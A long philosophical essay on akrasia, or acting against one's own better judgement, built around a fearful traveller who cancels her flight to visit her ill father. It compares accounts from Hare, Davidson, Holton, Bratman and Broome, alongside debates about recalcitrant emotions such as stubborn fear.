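# Acting against one's own values: inconsistency or a failure of perception

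## What it is to act against one's own values

People sometimes judge one course of action best, are free to take it, and knowingly take another. Philosophers call this akrasia, from a Greek word meaning a lack of mastery. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that it ever happens. Most philosophers now accept that it does, according to Christine Tappolet's encyclopedia entry *Weakness of Will*. They still disagree about how it can happen and what has gone wrong in the person who acts this way. Some look for an inconsistency among her attitudes, while others think she resembles someone taken in by a perceptual illusion.

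### The traveller and the two lines

A woman's father is ill in a city she can reach in time only by plane. She has looked up the accident figures and sincerely believes that flying is safe. After weighing the fare and the days off work against what a visit would mean to him, she judges that she ought to go. On the morning of the flight she is afraid. She opens the airline's website, reads the refund terms and cancels. If someone asked her as she cancelled, she would still say that flying is safe and that she ought to be on the plane.

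In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length lie one above the other. One ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that open outwards, and the line with the open fins looks longer. It still looks longer to someone who has measured both lines and knows they are equal.

An appearance, as the term is used here, is a state in which something seems a certain way to a person, whether or not she believes it is that way. The look of the lines is an appearance. Philosophers disagree about whether the traveller's fear is one too, so that the flight seems dangerous to her much as one line seems longer. Either way, her fear is a recalcitrant emotion, one that persists even though it conflicts with her judgement.

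Grzankowski argues in *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions* that a conflict between an emotion and a judgment calls for a change by itself, because nobody should fear a thing and deem it harmless at the same time. No change is called for when a pencil looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. The paper's abstract draws the same contrast between the Müller-Lyer lines and a rollercoaster that someone fears but deems safe. Sabine Döring disagrees, holding that irrationality begins only when a person acts on the emotion or reasons from it, a view that Armitage (2025) sets out to extend in *Preparing for the worst*. Grzankowski would therefore fault a passenger who trembles while boarding a plane she believes is safe, but Döring would not.

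The trembling passenger also shows that someone can have a recalcitrant emotion without being akratic. The traveller who cancels has a recalcitrant emotion too, since her fear conflicts with her belief that flying is safe, but she is akratic only because cancelling conflicts with her judgement that she ought to go.

### Values, verdicts and inconsistency

*Weakness of Will* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the usual definition of akrasia, which comes from a 1970 paper by Donald Davidson. An agent acts akratically if she does something intentionally, believes she could do something else instead, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. The traveller meets each condition, since she cancels on purpose, knows she could still leave for the airport, and thinks she should.

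Philosophers call the verdict in the last condition her better judgement, meaning her judgement about which option is better overall. This judgement can be mistaken. It also differs from a judgement that an option is better in some respect. Someone who knows that a week in Peoria is cheaper than a week in Paris, but thinks Paris is better overall, does not act against her better judgement when she picks Paris.

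An endorsed value is one that a person accepts on reflection as a guide to action, not merely an impulse she has. The traveller endorses looking after her parents when they are ill, but she doesn't endorse her urge to avoid aeroplanes, however strong it is. Because values compete, acting against one of them need not mean that anything is wrong with her. She would have done so if she had stayed at home to nurse a sick child. The troubling case is acting against the verdict she reached after weighing everything she values.

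A person's attitudes can be inconsistent in two ways, and much of the later argument depends on the difference. A contradiction consists in holding two attitudes whose contents cannot both be true, such as the belief that flying is safe and the belief that it is not. Someone who believes that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal does not contradict herself when they look unequal to her, because she does not believe that they are unequal. Incoherence consists in holding attitudes that one cannot rationally combine even though their contents do not contradict each other. For example, a person may intend to hear a lecture and believe that she must walk across the campus to hear it, yet have no intention of walking. Her attitudes are incoherent even if all her beliefs are true. The traveller at first seems to be incoherent in this way, since "I ought to go" and "I shall stay at home" can both be true.

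### Neighbouring failures

Several other things can make a person fall short of her values, and from outside they may look just like akrasia.

Ignorance is the simplest case. If the traveller had not known that her father was ill, or had believed that planes often crash, she would have acted on the facts as she understood them.

Timing distinguishes acting against one's judgement from changing one's mind. If she persuades herself before she reaches the website that her father will manage without her, she is doing what she thinks best when she cancels. She may have reached that conclusion dishonestly, but her action agrees with her judgement. This is why philosophers who speak of "strict" akratic action require the judgement and the action to occur at the same time.

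A hypocrite does not hold the judgement he seems to act against. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare pointed out that people sometimes use "ought" in an inverted-commas sense. A man who says he really ought to visit his father may mean only that most people would say so. He pays lip service to a standard he does not accept, and when he stays at home he goes against other people's judgement, not his own. A hypocrite may know that he does not accept the standard, whereas the traveller is sincere, and if she does not hold the value she professes, she is unaware of it.

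Compulsion is harder to separate from akrasia. If the traveller had panicked so badly that she could not have boarded, she would not have stayed behind freely. Hare thought many supposed cases of akrasia were like this, and cited Medea, whom he took to be powerless against her passions. J. L. Austin's example makes it hard to believe that all of them are. His college serves an ice-cream dessert with one segment for each diner, and Austin takes two. He does not snatch at the dish or lose control of himself, and he observes that people often succumb to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". A traveller who reads the refund terms before she cancels seems closer to Austin than to Medea.

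Gary Watson distinguished weakness from compulsion differently. In his view, which Tappolet summarises, neither the weak person nor the compulsive one can resist the desire. The weak person, however, could have resisted if she had developed and maintained normal self-control, and she is to blame for not doing so, whereas normal self-control would not be enough to resist a compulsive desire. Watson argues for this by asking why the weak person did not resist. If she chose not to, or thought resistance not worth the effort, she revised her judgement. If she misjudged how much effort it would take, she made a different sort of mistake. Each explanation of a free failure to resist therefore seems to describe something other than akrasia. The account is weakest in its treatment of blame, because people ordinarily blame the traveller for cancelling the flight, and a failure to train her self-control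 years earlier looks like a separate fault.

### Weakness of will in Holton's sense

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that "weakness of will" and "akrasia", which many writers use for the same thing, should be distinguished. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* he describes a man who finds that all the arguments are against eating meat but eats it anyway. The man is akratic whether or not he has ever resolved to stop. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and gives in each time to a rare steak, he is also weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits that he never intended to stop, his behaviour is odd and perhaps culpable, but people would not ordinarily call it weakness of will.

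According to Holton, a weak-willed person lacks the ability to keep a resolution. A resolution is an intention that a person forms partly to defeat contrary inclinations she expects to have later. She shows weakness of will when she unreasonably revises the resolution under pressure from those inclinations. But it is sometimes reasonable to give up a resolution. A person who has resolved to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, shows no weakness of will if she drinks after one day.

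The traveller could be akratic, weak-willed or both. If she resolved the week before to go even though she expected to be frightened, then in cancelling she is both. If she judged all along that she ought to go but never resolved to, she is only akratic. Yao's *Strong-willed Akrasia* explores another combination, in which someone is strong-willed in acting against her best judgement. An example might be a woman who swore after a rough landing never to fly again, and who keeps her word while judging that she now ought to break it, although Holton would ask whether she was being resolute or merely stubborn.

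Holton also claimed that ordinary speakers mean only the abandoned resolution when they talk of weakness of will. He has since withdrawn that claim because of evidence he helped to collect. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, May and Holton (2010) gave 97 people one of four short stories and asked how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the main character displayed weakness of will. A dieter who ate doughnuts against both his judgement and his plan scored 5.57 on average. A wife who began an affair that she thought wrong but had planned scored 4.29. A boy who decided to play in a football game although he thought it best not to, then lost his nerve and missed it, scored 4.19. A wife who had neither judged nor resolved against her affair scored 3.08. Because these stories also differed in many other ways, May and Holton repeated the test on 274 students with four closely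 matched stories about a skydiver. Judgement and resolution again both made a difference, though the averages were about a point lower, ranging from 4.01 when he acted against both to 2.00 when he acted against neither.

May and Holton tentatively conclude that the everyday notion of weakness of will is a loose cluster, in which acting against one's judgement and breaking a resolution each count towards weakness of will but neither is enough alone. A further experiment suggested that people also rate an action as more weak-willed when it is bad. "Weakness of will" is therefore an awkward term for careful work, and "akrasia" is better for acting against a judgement one still holds.

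### The puzzle

The difficulty comes from two statements in the Brains Blog roundtable *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* that cannot both be true. The first, from common-sense psychology, is that if a person judges it better to do A than B and believes she is free to do A, she will try to do A rather than B if she tries to do either. The second, an observation about what people do, is that a person sometimes judges it better to do A and believes she is free to do it, but tries to do B. Davidson gave the problem its best-known form, as three principles that each seem right but seem impossible to hold together.

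Giving up the psychological principle altogether creates serious problems. Hare compared judging an action best with judging a stone the roundest in the vicinity. If someone identifies the roundest stone and then picks up a different one, nobody needs an explanation. If judgements about what is best had no closer tie to action than that, the traveller's conduct would need no explanation either. But it plainly does, and her friends would wonder whether she had really meant to go. Without a closer tie, deliberation would also lose much of its point, since people commonly work out what is best in order to decide what to do.

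Denying the report is no easier. People seem to act akratically every week, and the definition of akrasia contains no obvious contradiction. People also hold one another responsible for akratic actions, as Tappolet notes, and that would be unfair if nobody ever performed one freely. *Making Sense of Akrasia* states the two intuitions as a paradox: "akrasia is impossible, and it happens all the time".

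The natural solution is to weaken the principle. Judging an act best *normally* moves a person to do it, and when it does not, something has gone wrong with her. Most writers accept some version of this. It makes akrasia possible, but it does not identify what has gone wrong. The traveller was free and well informed, and she had not changed her mind, so her mistake still needs to be explained.

### Four answers

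On one view, she holds contradictory judgements. She believes that flying is safe and that she ought to go, but she also believes that it is dangerous or that she ought to stay, and she should drop the mistaken belief. On a second view, her judgement and her intention are incoherent together without contradicting each other, and she should change one or the other. On a third, akrasia resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion. The flight appears dangerous, or staying appears better, and her mistake is to act on that appearance instead of resisting it. On a fourth, she never fully held the value she professed, and she was mistaken about what she valued.

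One of these answers might be right about the traveller and another about Austin and his dessert. But they lead to quite different recommendations for any single case.

If the traveller has a false belief about flying, she needs evidence. But evidence often fails, which counts against this diagnosis. *The Case of a Fear of Flying*, an essay in a student journal, observes that the fear does not easily subside however many safety statistics a person sees. If she is incoherent, more facts will not help. She can restore coherence by going to the airport or by ceasing to judge that she ought to go, and coherence alone gives her no reason to prefer going. If she is giving in to an appearance, she may have to leave the fear in place and limit its effect on what she does, for instance by asking a friend to travel with her and hold the tickets. If she does not fully hold the value, such arrangements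 would only force her into a visit she does not care about enough. She would do better to find out what she does care about, and then either commit herself to her father or stop claiming that she has.

How much blame she deserves also depends on the explanation. Nobody blames a person for seeing two equal lines as unequal. If the flight looks dangerous to her in the same way, she can be blamed only for acting on the appearance, and how much should depend on how hard it was to resist. Watson, who thought that weak-willed people cannot resist at the time, held that shame suits their lapses better than guilt and indignation do. If the traveller holds contradictory beliefs, she has reasoned badly, and her father might forgive that quite readily. She has less of an excuse if she saw clearly what she ought to do and could have done it, but didn't. If she never fully valued visiting him, the charge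 of irrationality is weaker, because what she did fits what she cares about. Her father could still make the moral complaint that she cared less about him than she had led them both to believe, which he would probably find worse.

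## The view that the agent holds contradictory judgements

A fairly simple explanation of the traveller's conduct is that she holds two judgements that cannot both be true, and acts on one while sincerely reporting the other. Her mistake would then be the ordinary one of believing contradictory things. Hare did not hold this view, but his account of "ought" gives a reason to look for a second judgement. It connects judgement to action so closely that anyone who acts freely against one judgement would seem to need another to act on.

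### Hare on "ought"

Hare began from the idea that judgements about what one ought to do exist to guide conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out how he argued from this to the impossibility of akrasia. A judgement guides conduct only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?", and no description of the world can answer that. The traveller could know the fare, the accident figures and her father's prognosis and still have to decide whether to go. Hare thought that only a command addressed to oneself would answer the question, so "I ought to go" must entail "Let me go". Someone who claims to accept the first but rejects the second has not really accepted the first.

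The last step is Hare's claim that sincerely accepting a command to oneself means carrying it out, just as sincerely accepting a statement means believing it. The claim applies only when the moment has come and one is physically and psychologically able to act. Hare called it a tautology. It follows that "everyone always does what he thinks he ought to" if he can. If the traveller could have gone and did not, she did not judge, in the full sense, that she ought to go.

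This claim is stronger than the familiar advice to watch what people do and ignore what they say. Hare did think that a person's choices were the best evidence of their principles, but such evidence can mislead. His argument makes the connection logical, so that the traveller's judgement follows from her choice.

Hare therefore has to class the traveller with either the powerless Medea or the hypocrite and his inverted-commas "ought". He drew finer distinctions in later work, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* treat these as his two principal categories. Neither contains a conflict between a judgement and a free action, since Medea does not act freely and the hypocrite does not make the judgement. The traveller also could not accept two opposed commands at once. A person can perhaps believe something and also believe its denial, but on Hare's view, to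 accept a command about what to do now is to obey it, and nobody can both board a plane and stay at home.

Hare's argument is weakest at the last step. A parachutist on her first jump may accept the instruction to jump, go to the door and stay in the plane, and her instructor would not conclude that she had only pretended to accept it. Hare could reply that she was psychologically unable to jump, but he would then need evidence beyond the fact that she did not jump. In Austin's example, he calmly takes a second segment of dessert, and nothing suggests that he was unable to refrain. By calling the step a tautology, Hare settles only how he will use the word "accept". The traveller still reached some conclusion when she weighed the fare against the visit, and most people would call it a judgement that she ought to go.

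Hare thought the only alternative was to treat "I ought to go" like the judgement about the roundest stone, with no special bearing on action. But judgement could be closely connected to action without always leading to it. Or the connection could hold in every case, and the traveller could have a second judgement that Hare overlooked.

### Emotions as judgements

Her fear is the obvious place to look for a contradictory judgement. Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum hold that emotions are judgements, and *Stubborn emotions, stubborn beliefs* (Pendoley, 2023) counts both among those who identify emotions with beliefs or similar states. A weaker version holds that a judgement is only one necessary part of an emotion, perhaps alongside a desire or a bodily response. Philosophers call both versions cognitivism or judgementalism, though "the judgement theory" is a plainer name. On either version,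 fearing a flight involves at least judging it dangerous. Likewise, in an example from Grzankowski's *The Real Trouble With Recalcitrant Emotions* (2017), Sally can be angry with Sam only if she believes that he has wronged her.

One attraction that Grzankowski finds in the theory is that judgements, like emotions, are about things, including distant ones. Fear of flying, for example, is about flying. The theory's older rival, which goes back to William James, identifies emotions with perceptions of changes in one's own body, but a racing heart feels much the same before a flight as before a job interview. Another attraction is that the theory explains how an emotion can be mistaken, which a racing heart cannot be. Fear of a harmless dog is wrong for the same reason as the belief that the dog is dangerous.

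People also have reasons for their emotions and revise those emotions when the reasons change. A student who believes she has failed an exam goes from dread to relief when she sees that she passed. Solomon observed that people who are angry because they think their car was stolen will often calm down once they learn that it wasn't. Pendoley argues that emotions usually change in this way, and that those that persist are exceptions. This is a difficulty for anyone who likens fear to the Müller-Lyer illusion, because the lines still look unequal after we measure them.

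The theory explains action just as easily. If the traveller judges that the flight is dangerous and wants to stay alive, that judgement and desire are enough to explain why she cancels, without any special force of passion.

This view also explains why something seems wrong with the fearful flyer. She judges the flight dangerous because she fears it, and safe because she has read the accident figures. Rationality plausibly requires people not to hold contradictory judgements, so she has broken a rule that nearly everyone accepts. Those who compare fear to an illusion have more trouble finding any fault in her, as the philosopher Bennett Helm objects.

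### The charge of excessive irrationality

Critics of the judgement theory think it makes people out to be far more irrational than they are. Patricia Greenspan raised this objection in 1981 with the case of Fido, a lovable and toothless dog. A woman, named Pat in *The Real Trouble With Recalcitrant Emotions*, knows and says that Fido is harmless, yet she trembles and runs away when she meets him. Greenspan stipulates that Pat is rational by ordinary standards. If fear involves a judgement of danger, Pat judges both that Fido is dangerous and that he is not. But a rational person does not hold contradictory judgements. Together these assumptions imply that Pat is both rational and not rational, so one of them must be false. Most philosophers have rejected the judgement theory.

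Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson objected in 2003 that the theory can allow for such fears only by attributing "peculiarly conflicted beliefs" to people. In their 2012 introduction to the emotions, Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni asked whether anyone should save the theory by attributing "a radical form of irrationality" to a man who is terrified of a spider he firmly believes is harmless.

A defender could answer that Pat is irrational. People do call someone who is frightened of a gentle dog irrational, and it is not absurd to ascribe contradictory beliefs to an irrational person. This answers Greenspan's version of the argument, but critics can restate it as a point about degree. Imagine a passenger who says that the plane is perfectly safe and that it is a death trap, and who stands by both statements. The other passengers would find her baffling. If a second passenger said that she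 knew the plane was safe but was frightened all the same, several of them would sympathise. On the judgement theory, both women have the same pair of beliefs, so it is hard to see why people react to them so differently.

A further problem is that stubborn fears are common. Grzankowski points out that people usually update their beliefs easily when they get new information. The exceptions tend to be beliefs tied to a person's identity or deepest commitments, and few people have commitments of that kind about the safety of a glass bridge over a canyon. If fear of the bridge were a belief, it should normally disappear once the visitor learned how strong the glass was.

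### Divided and stubborn beliefs

Pendoley reports in a note that Nussbaum replies that a person with a recalcitrant emotion alternates between the two judgements rather than holding both at once. This removes the grave irrationality, since changing one's mind back and forth is a lesser fault than holding a contradiction. The reply fits some anxious people well, but not the traveller, who would say that flying is safe even as she cancels. And if her judgement about whether to go changes along with her view of the danger, she never acts against a judgement she still holds, so her case is no longer akrasia.

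Another reply is that the agent holds both judgements but thinks of their subject in two ways. The *Notes to Weakness of Will* recall Davidson's example of a man who thinks it best not to send a valentine to Margery Morningstar, but sends one to Margery Eveningstar because he does not know that they are the same woman. He might also believe that a valentine would annoy Morningstar but not Eveningstar. Those beliefs cannot both be true, but he has made no mistake in reasoning. This idea is familiar from responses to Saul Kripke's puzzle about belief. *The Real Trouble With Recalcitrant Emotions* applies it to Pat, who may be rational if the concept of Fido in her fear differs from the one in her belief.

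Pat would object that she is thinking of the same dog in the same way. Grzankowski answers with a thought experiment meant to show that she could be wrong about this. Oscar sees the singer Pavarotti swimming in a hotel pool. That night someone moves him, without his knowledge, to a planet that looks exactly like Earth, where Pavarotti has a double. Years later Oscar watches the double on stage, remembers the pool, and concludes that Pavarotti swims and sings. He has mistaken two men for one, and he could not discover by introspection that he is using two concepts. Introspection therefore cannot guarantee that Pat is using only one.

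This reply achieves less than it seems to, and Grzankowski does not claim that it rescues the theory. If even one rational person fears a dog and judges it harmless under a single concept, Greenspan's argument still works against the theory. Its defenders must therefore hold that in every such case people use two concepts without being able to tell. Grzankowski rightly finds it implausible that people are so blind to their own thoughts. Oscar came to have two such concepts only because he was kidnapped and taken to another planet, while the traveller has only a booking reference and a dread of that flight. The reply also gives up one of the theory's advantages, because the man with the valentine has done nothing irrational, and if the traveller is like him, she hasn't either.

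Beliefs might instead be divided by where the mind keeps them. According to the fragmentation hypothesis, developed by the philosophers Joseph Bendaña and Eric Mandelbaum, a person has several stores of beliefs rather than a single one that she checks for consistency, and different situations call up different stores. The traveller might have formed the belief that flying is dangerous during a rough landing, long before she read any accident figures, and the new belief might never have displaced the old one. On this view, contradictory beliefs are ordinary and can last, but the explanation works best when the two beliefs are never called up together. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin allows that people hold incompatible beliefs only if at least one of the beliefs is inaccessible to them. The traveller, however, is aware of her fear and her confidence in the airline at the same time, and she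 can feel the conflict between them.

Pendoley tries to answer this difficulty with experiments. In one, from 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of invented news reports about a warehouse fire. The fifth report mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire began. The researchers later told the readers that neither had been there, correcting one group immediately and another at the end of the series. More than 90 per cent remembered the correction and said they accepted it, yet 90 per cent still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. Pendoley concludes that the readers seem to have held contradictory beliefs about something in which they had no emotional stake. But they may have used the most vivid part of the story to explain the fire without believing it. Pendoley also concedes that the readers may not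 have noticed the contradiction, whereas the traveller has noticed it.

Pendoley cites a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson as a case in which people do notice that their beliefs clash. Participants read an article that a newspaper had supposedly suppressed because it would devastate the Christian world. It reported new evidence that the New Testament's writers knew that Jesus was not the son of God. Some participants who had believed in his divinity said that they accepted the report, and afterwards their belief was stronger. Pendoley takes them to have knowingly accepted a claim and its denial. But they may have accepted only that the gospel writers privately doubted Jesus's divinity, and thought that the writers were wrong. Pendoley also acknowledges that later attempts to find beliefs growing stronger in the face of contrary evidence have had mixed results. It is better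 established that people rate evidence as stronger when it agrees with what they already think. That makes beliefs slow to change, but it does not show that people knowingly hold a belief together with its denial.

Pendoley has a good answer to the possible objection that a state so insensitive to evidence is not a belief. A belief can fall short of the standards for beliefs and still be one, just as blurred vision is still vision. If that is right, the failure of safety statistics to calm a frightened flyer is much weaker evidence against the judgement theory than it seemed, because the flyer may just have a stubborn belief. Sacco (2025), in *Recalcitrant Emotions and the Two Dogmas of Rationalism*, defends a cognitive account of these emotions along related lines, using findings from behavioural economics about how ordinary people depart from the standards of rationality.

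Pendoley thinks contradictory beliefs may sometimes even be reasonable. A careful author has checked every statement in her long book and believes each one, but she also believes that a book of that length must contain a mistake somewhere. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet nobody thinks worse of her for it. Pendoley compares her to someone who has just checked that the stove is off but remembers having once checked it and left the gas on. His lingering fear seems reasonable, but it also seems to involve no contradiction, because "the stove is almost certainly off" and "it might be on" can both be true. The same goes for a traveller who fears only that her plane might be the rare one that crashes. Whether belief in general comes in degrees is a separate question, but in her case the reply works by giving up the claim that she contradicts herself.

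These replies weaken the charge of excessive irrationality, because people probably hold contradictory beliefs more often than the critics assumed, and for less alarming reasons. They work less well for the traveller, who knows that her fear conflicts with what she believes, and they also leave open whether her fear is a belief at all. Pendoley accordingly concludes only that the stubbornness of emotions does not show that they contain no beliefs.

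### From danger to "ought"

Suppose that the fear is a judgement, and that the traveller believes flying is both safe and dangerous. Her contradictory judgements are then about whether flying is safe. But she is akratic because she acts against a different judgement, that she ought to go, and the danger doesn't settle whether she ought to. People sometimes judge that they ought to make a dangerous journey to see a sick parent, and they may be right.

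The theory can explain why she cancels only if she also concluded from the danger that staying at home is better. She would then judge both that going is better than staying and that staying is better than going, which cannot both be true. This is the most promising form of the view. It preserves much of what Hare wanted, because in cancelling she would still be acting on one of her two judgements about what is best. It would even explain how she could read the refund terms so carefully, as people do when carrying out a decision.

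There is little evidence for that second verdict. Her trembling is some evidence that she judges the flight dangerous, but the only evidence that she judges it better to stay is that she stays, and when asked, she denies judging it better. If her conduct is enough to prove the verdict, then no akratic action could count against the theory, and it becomes as hard to test as Hare's tautology. The problem is clearer in Austin's dessert example, because he isn't afraid of anything. He would have to judge, against his own principles, that it was better on the whole to take two segments, and the only sign of that judgement is that he took them. He did want the ice cream, but people want many things that they do not judge it best to have.

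## The view that the agent is incoherent without contradicting herself

Donald Davidson also thought that an akratic person makes two judgements, one in favour of each course, but he denied that they contradict each other. On his account they differ in logical form, much as "all the evidence points to the butler" differs from "the butler did it". A person can accept one and reject the other without contradicting herself. Davidson gave this account in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?*, a 1970 essay reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). Most later writers think the account fails to show how akrasia is possible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though many share Davidson's view of what is wrong with the akratic person.

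### Three principles

Davidson's puzzle consists of three claims, each of which struck him as close to self-evident:

1. If someone wants to do one thing more than another, and believes she is free to do either, she will do the one she wants more if she intentionally does either of them.
2. If someone judges one thing better to do than another, she wants to do it more.
3. Some actions are akratic.

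The traveller judges that going would be better than staying. Given the link between judging and wanting, she wants to go more than she wants to stay. She believes she could do either, so given the link between wanting and acting, she will go if she intentionally does one or the other. But she intentionally stays. So either one of the links fails or she did not judge that going was better. This reasoning doesn't depend on the details of her case, so it seems that nobody ever acts akratically.

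The link between wanting and acting draws on Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that trying to get something is the primitive sign of wanting it. If a man says he wants tea more than coffee, but takes the coffee when both are in front of him, we wonder whether he meant what he said. Davidson called the link between judging and wanting a mild form of internalism, the view that nobody can make a value judgement without being moved by it. He separated it from any theory of what "better" means. Hare had argued that the puzzle arises only because moral judgements prescribe actions. Davidson replied that a person could use "better" to mean "productive of more pleasure" and still face the puzzle, provided she always wants whatever she thinks will produce more pleasure.

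The obvious way to avoid the puzzle is to deny that people always want what they judge better. The traveller, for example, certainly doesn't feel like flying. Davidson suspected that people who deny this are restricting "want" to what attracts them on selfish or purely personal grounds. In a wider sense she may well want to go, just as people want to have a bad tooth pulled. He admitted that he could not prove this without begging the question. He argued more firmly that the puzzle arises again for any expression that can convincingly replace "wants" in both claims.

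He also wanted to separate the puzzle from the idea that pleasure overcomes morality. In his example, a man has just relaxed in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and getting up would spoil his calm and perhaps his night's sleep, so he judges that it would be better to stay in bed. Yet he wearily gets up and brushes them.

### Judgements that depend on reasons

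Davidson thought the three claims only appear to conflict because philosophers have misunderstood how people reason about what to do. On an account that goes back to Aristotle, a person reaches a practical conclusion by applying a general principle to a particular case. For example, a woman who wants to know the time sees that she can find out by looking at her watch, concludes that looking is desirable, and looks.

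The traveller could reason in this way twice. First, visiting a sick parent is better than not visiting, and going would be visiting a sick parent, so going is better than staying. Second, avoiding terror is better than undergoing it, and staying would avoid terror, so staying is better than going. She accepts all the premises, yet the conclusions contradict each other, because two options cannot each be better than the other.

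This difficulty also arises without akrasia. A braver traveller who boards the plane could make the same two arguments, and so could anyone who can save a life only by lying. Davidson rejected the picture because it would let every such person derive a contradiction from things she rightly believes.

He found the remedy in reasoning about evidence. Suppose that if the barometer falls, it will almost certainly rain, and that if the sky is red at night, it almost certainly won't. If both happen on the same evening, we seem entitled to conclude that it almost certainly will rain and that it almost certainly won't. The philosopher Carl Hempel had explained the mistake. "Almost certainly" describes how strongly the evidence supports the forecast, so we cannot state the forecast without the evidence and keep the "almost certainly".

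Davidson treated reasons for action in the same way. He wrote "pf", for *prima facie*, to stand for a relation between a judgement and the reasons that support it. The traveller's two arguments then lead only to these conclusions:

pf(going is better than staying, going would let me see my father)

pf(staying is better than going, staying would spare me the terror)

Both can be true, as it can be true that the barometer points to rain and the sky points to a dry day. She can also put more reasons into the second place, until it holds everything she thinks relevant. Davidson called that whole set *e*. Her better judgement, the one she would express by saying that all things considered she ought to go, is then

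pf(going is better than staying, *e*)

This judgement does not follow logically from the two above it. Davidson conceded that nobody knows a general formula for combining reasons, and weather forecasters have the same problem with evidence.

However many reasons *e* contains, the judgement still only relates those reasons to a conclusion. An unconditional judgement, such as that going is better than staying or that staying is better than going, has no place for reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the traveller to the detective Hercule Poirot, who might remark that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard and still not have concluded that Mustard is guilty.

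On Davidson's account, intentional action follows unconditional judgements, and the links between judging, wanting and acting hold only for judgements of that kind. The judgement in the definition of akrasia is made *all things considered*, which makes it conditional, so all three claims can be true. The traveller judges that, in the light of everything she knows and cares about, going is better. She also judges, unconditionally, that staying is better, and she stays. The 1970 essay does not quite spell out this last judgement. According to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it becomes clearer in a 1978 paper, where Davidson identified intentions with unconditional judgements, so that intending to stay is the same as judging unconditionally that staying is better.

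### The principle of continence

If Poirot said that all the evidence pointed to Mustard and then concluded that the butler did it, he would have reasoned badly without contradicting himself. Hempel and Rudolf Carnap held that a rational person believes the hypothesis that all her available relevant evidence supports, and that this rule is not part of the logic of evidence. Davidson proposed a counterpart for action, the principle of continence: "perform the action judged best on the basis of all available relevant reasons".

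The traveller violates it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain the violation with someone who eats a cake because it is delicious, although she judges that its effect on her health matters more. She draws her unconditional conclusion from only some of her reasons, after judging that all of them together support the opposite conclusion. In the same way, the traveller acts on the thought that staying would spare her the terror, although she had already judged this a weaker reason than seeing her father.

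Davidson held that a person can reject what she thinks all her reasons support, although this may seem impossible because by definition nothing relevant has been left out. He distinguished between a reason justifying a conclusion in the agent's eyes and causing her to draw it. He believed that reasons cause actions, but denied that the best reason must be the strongest cause. The traveller's fear can cause her to conclude that staying is better even if she thinks the fear is a poor reason to conclude this.

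She has a reason for staying at home, but no reason for letting it prevail over the reasons she thinks better. Davidson said that such a person finds in her own behaviour "something essentially surd", meaning something that no reason of hers can explain. This gives the account an advantage over the view that she holds contradictory judgements. If she believed that staying was better on the whole, her behaviour ought to make sense to her while she was acting on that belief. But people who act against their better judgement are often as puzzled by it as their friends are.

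### Acting against an unconditional judgement

Michael Bratman objected in 1979 with the case of Sam, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Sam is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine, although he needs a clear head early the next morning. A friend asks how he can have thought it best to drink. Sam replies that he isn't stupid enough to think that, and says, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking."

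Sam seems to have reached an unconditional conclusion and acted against it. If Davidson's links between judging, wanting and acting hold as he stated them, nobody can do that. Davidson would have to say that Sam thinks abstaining best only in the light of his reasons, and that his unconditional judgement favours the wine. A defender could add that people often leave the phrase "all things considered" unspoken, so Sam's words do not settle which judgement he is reporting. But the only sign that Sam judges drinking better is that he drinks, and when asked, he denies that he judges it better. The suggestion that the traveller contradicts herself about what is best had the same problem. Inferring Sam's judgement from his drinking also brings Davidson uncomfortably close to Hare, who let a person's conduct decide what she had really judged.

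Another reply is that Davidson never committed himself to the exact wording of his principles, which he admitted were open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes therefore call it an overstatement to say that he rules out cases like Sam's. But if the principles are softened so that judging something better only *usually* makes a person want it more, then the three claims never conflicted, and nobody needs two kinds of judgement to reconcile them.

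Some philosophers accept that consequence. Alfred Mele holds that the strength of a person's desire can be out of proportion to the value she places on what she desires. For example, a reward that seems close can move her more than she thinks it should. The traveller will feel the relief of cancelling within seconds, while her father is a day's journey away. Michael Stocker similarly holds that whether a judgement moves someone depends partly on mood, energy and interest. Critics reply that a person who is moved by a desire against her own assessment seems to be a victim of compulsion. I doubt that this follows in every case, because she may be able to resist a desire even when it is stronger than she thinks it deserves to be. If the traveller would have put the laptop away had her father rung, she could have resisted her desire to cancel.

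*Making Sense of Akrasia* takes a middle position, tracing the dispute to the assumption that fully intentional action must come from deliberation. A father who bends to pick up a small child with outstretched arms acts intentionally without reflecting, and akratic actions might be skilled, unreflective actions of this kind. The proposal seems right for a smoker who lights another cigarette while talking, but it is less convincing for the traveller, because reading the refund terms suggests deliberation.

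*Acting against your better judgement* (2021) keeps Davidson's two judgements but distinguishes them by perspective. A weak-willed person makes one from the perspective she actually occupies and the other from the perspective she thinks she ought to occupy. Sam could perhaps accept that description, since he need not deny that the wine looks good from the perspective he actually occupies.

I think Bratman's objection succeeds against Davidson's explanation of how akrasia is possible, but it weakens his account of what is wrong with akrasia much less. If Sam has drawn an unconditional conclusion and is drinking anyway, his judgement and his conduct fit together even worse than Davidson supposed.

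### The enkratic requirement

More recent work on rationality sets aside the distinction between the two kinds of judgement and describes the bad fit directly. In *Reasons and rationality*, Broome holds that a rational person intends to do whatever she believes she ought to do. He calls this requirement enkrasia, and an akratic person violates it. His other requirements of rationality include intending the means to one's ends and avoiding contradictory beliefs.

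Broome (2013) explains in *Enkrasia* that this wording is rough and that an exact one is complicated. For example, the traveller may believe that she ought to be calm on the plane without believing that she can become calm by intending to. If so, her lack of an intention to be calm hardly counts against her.

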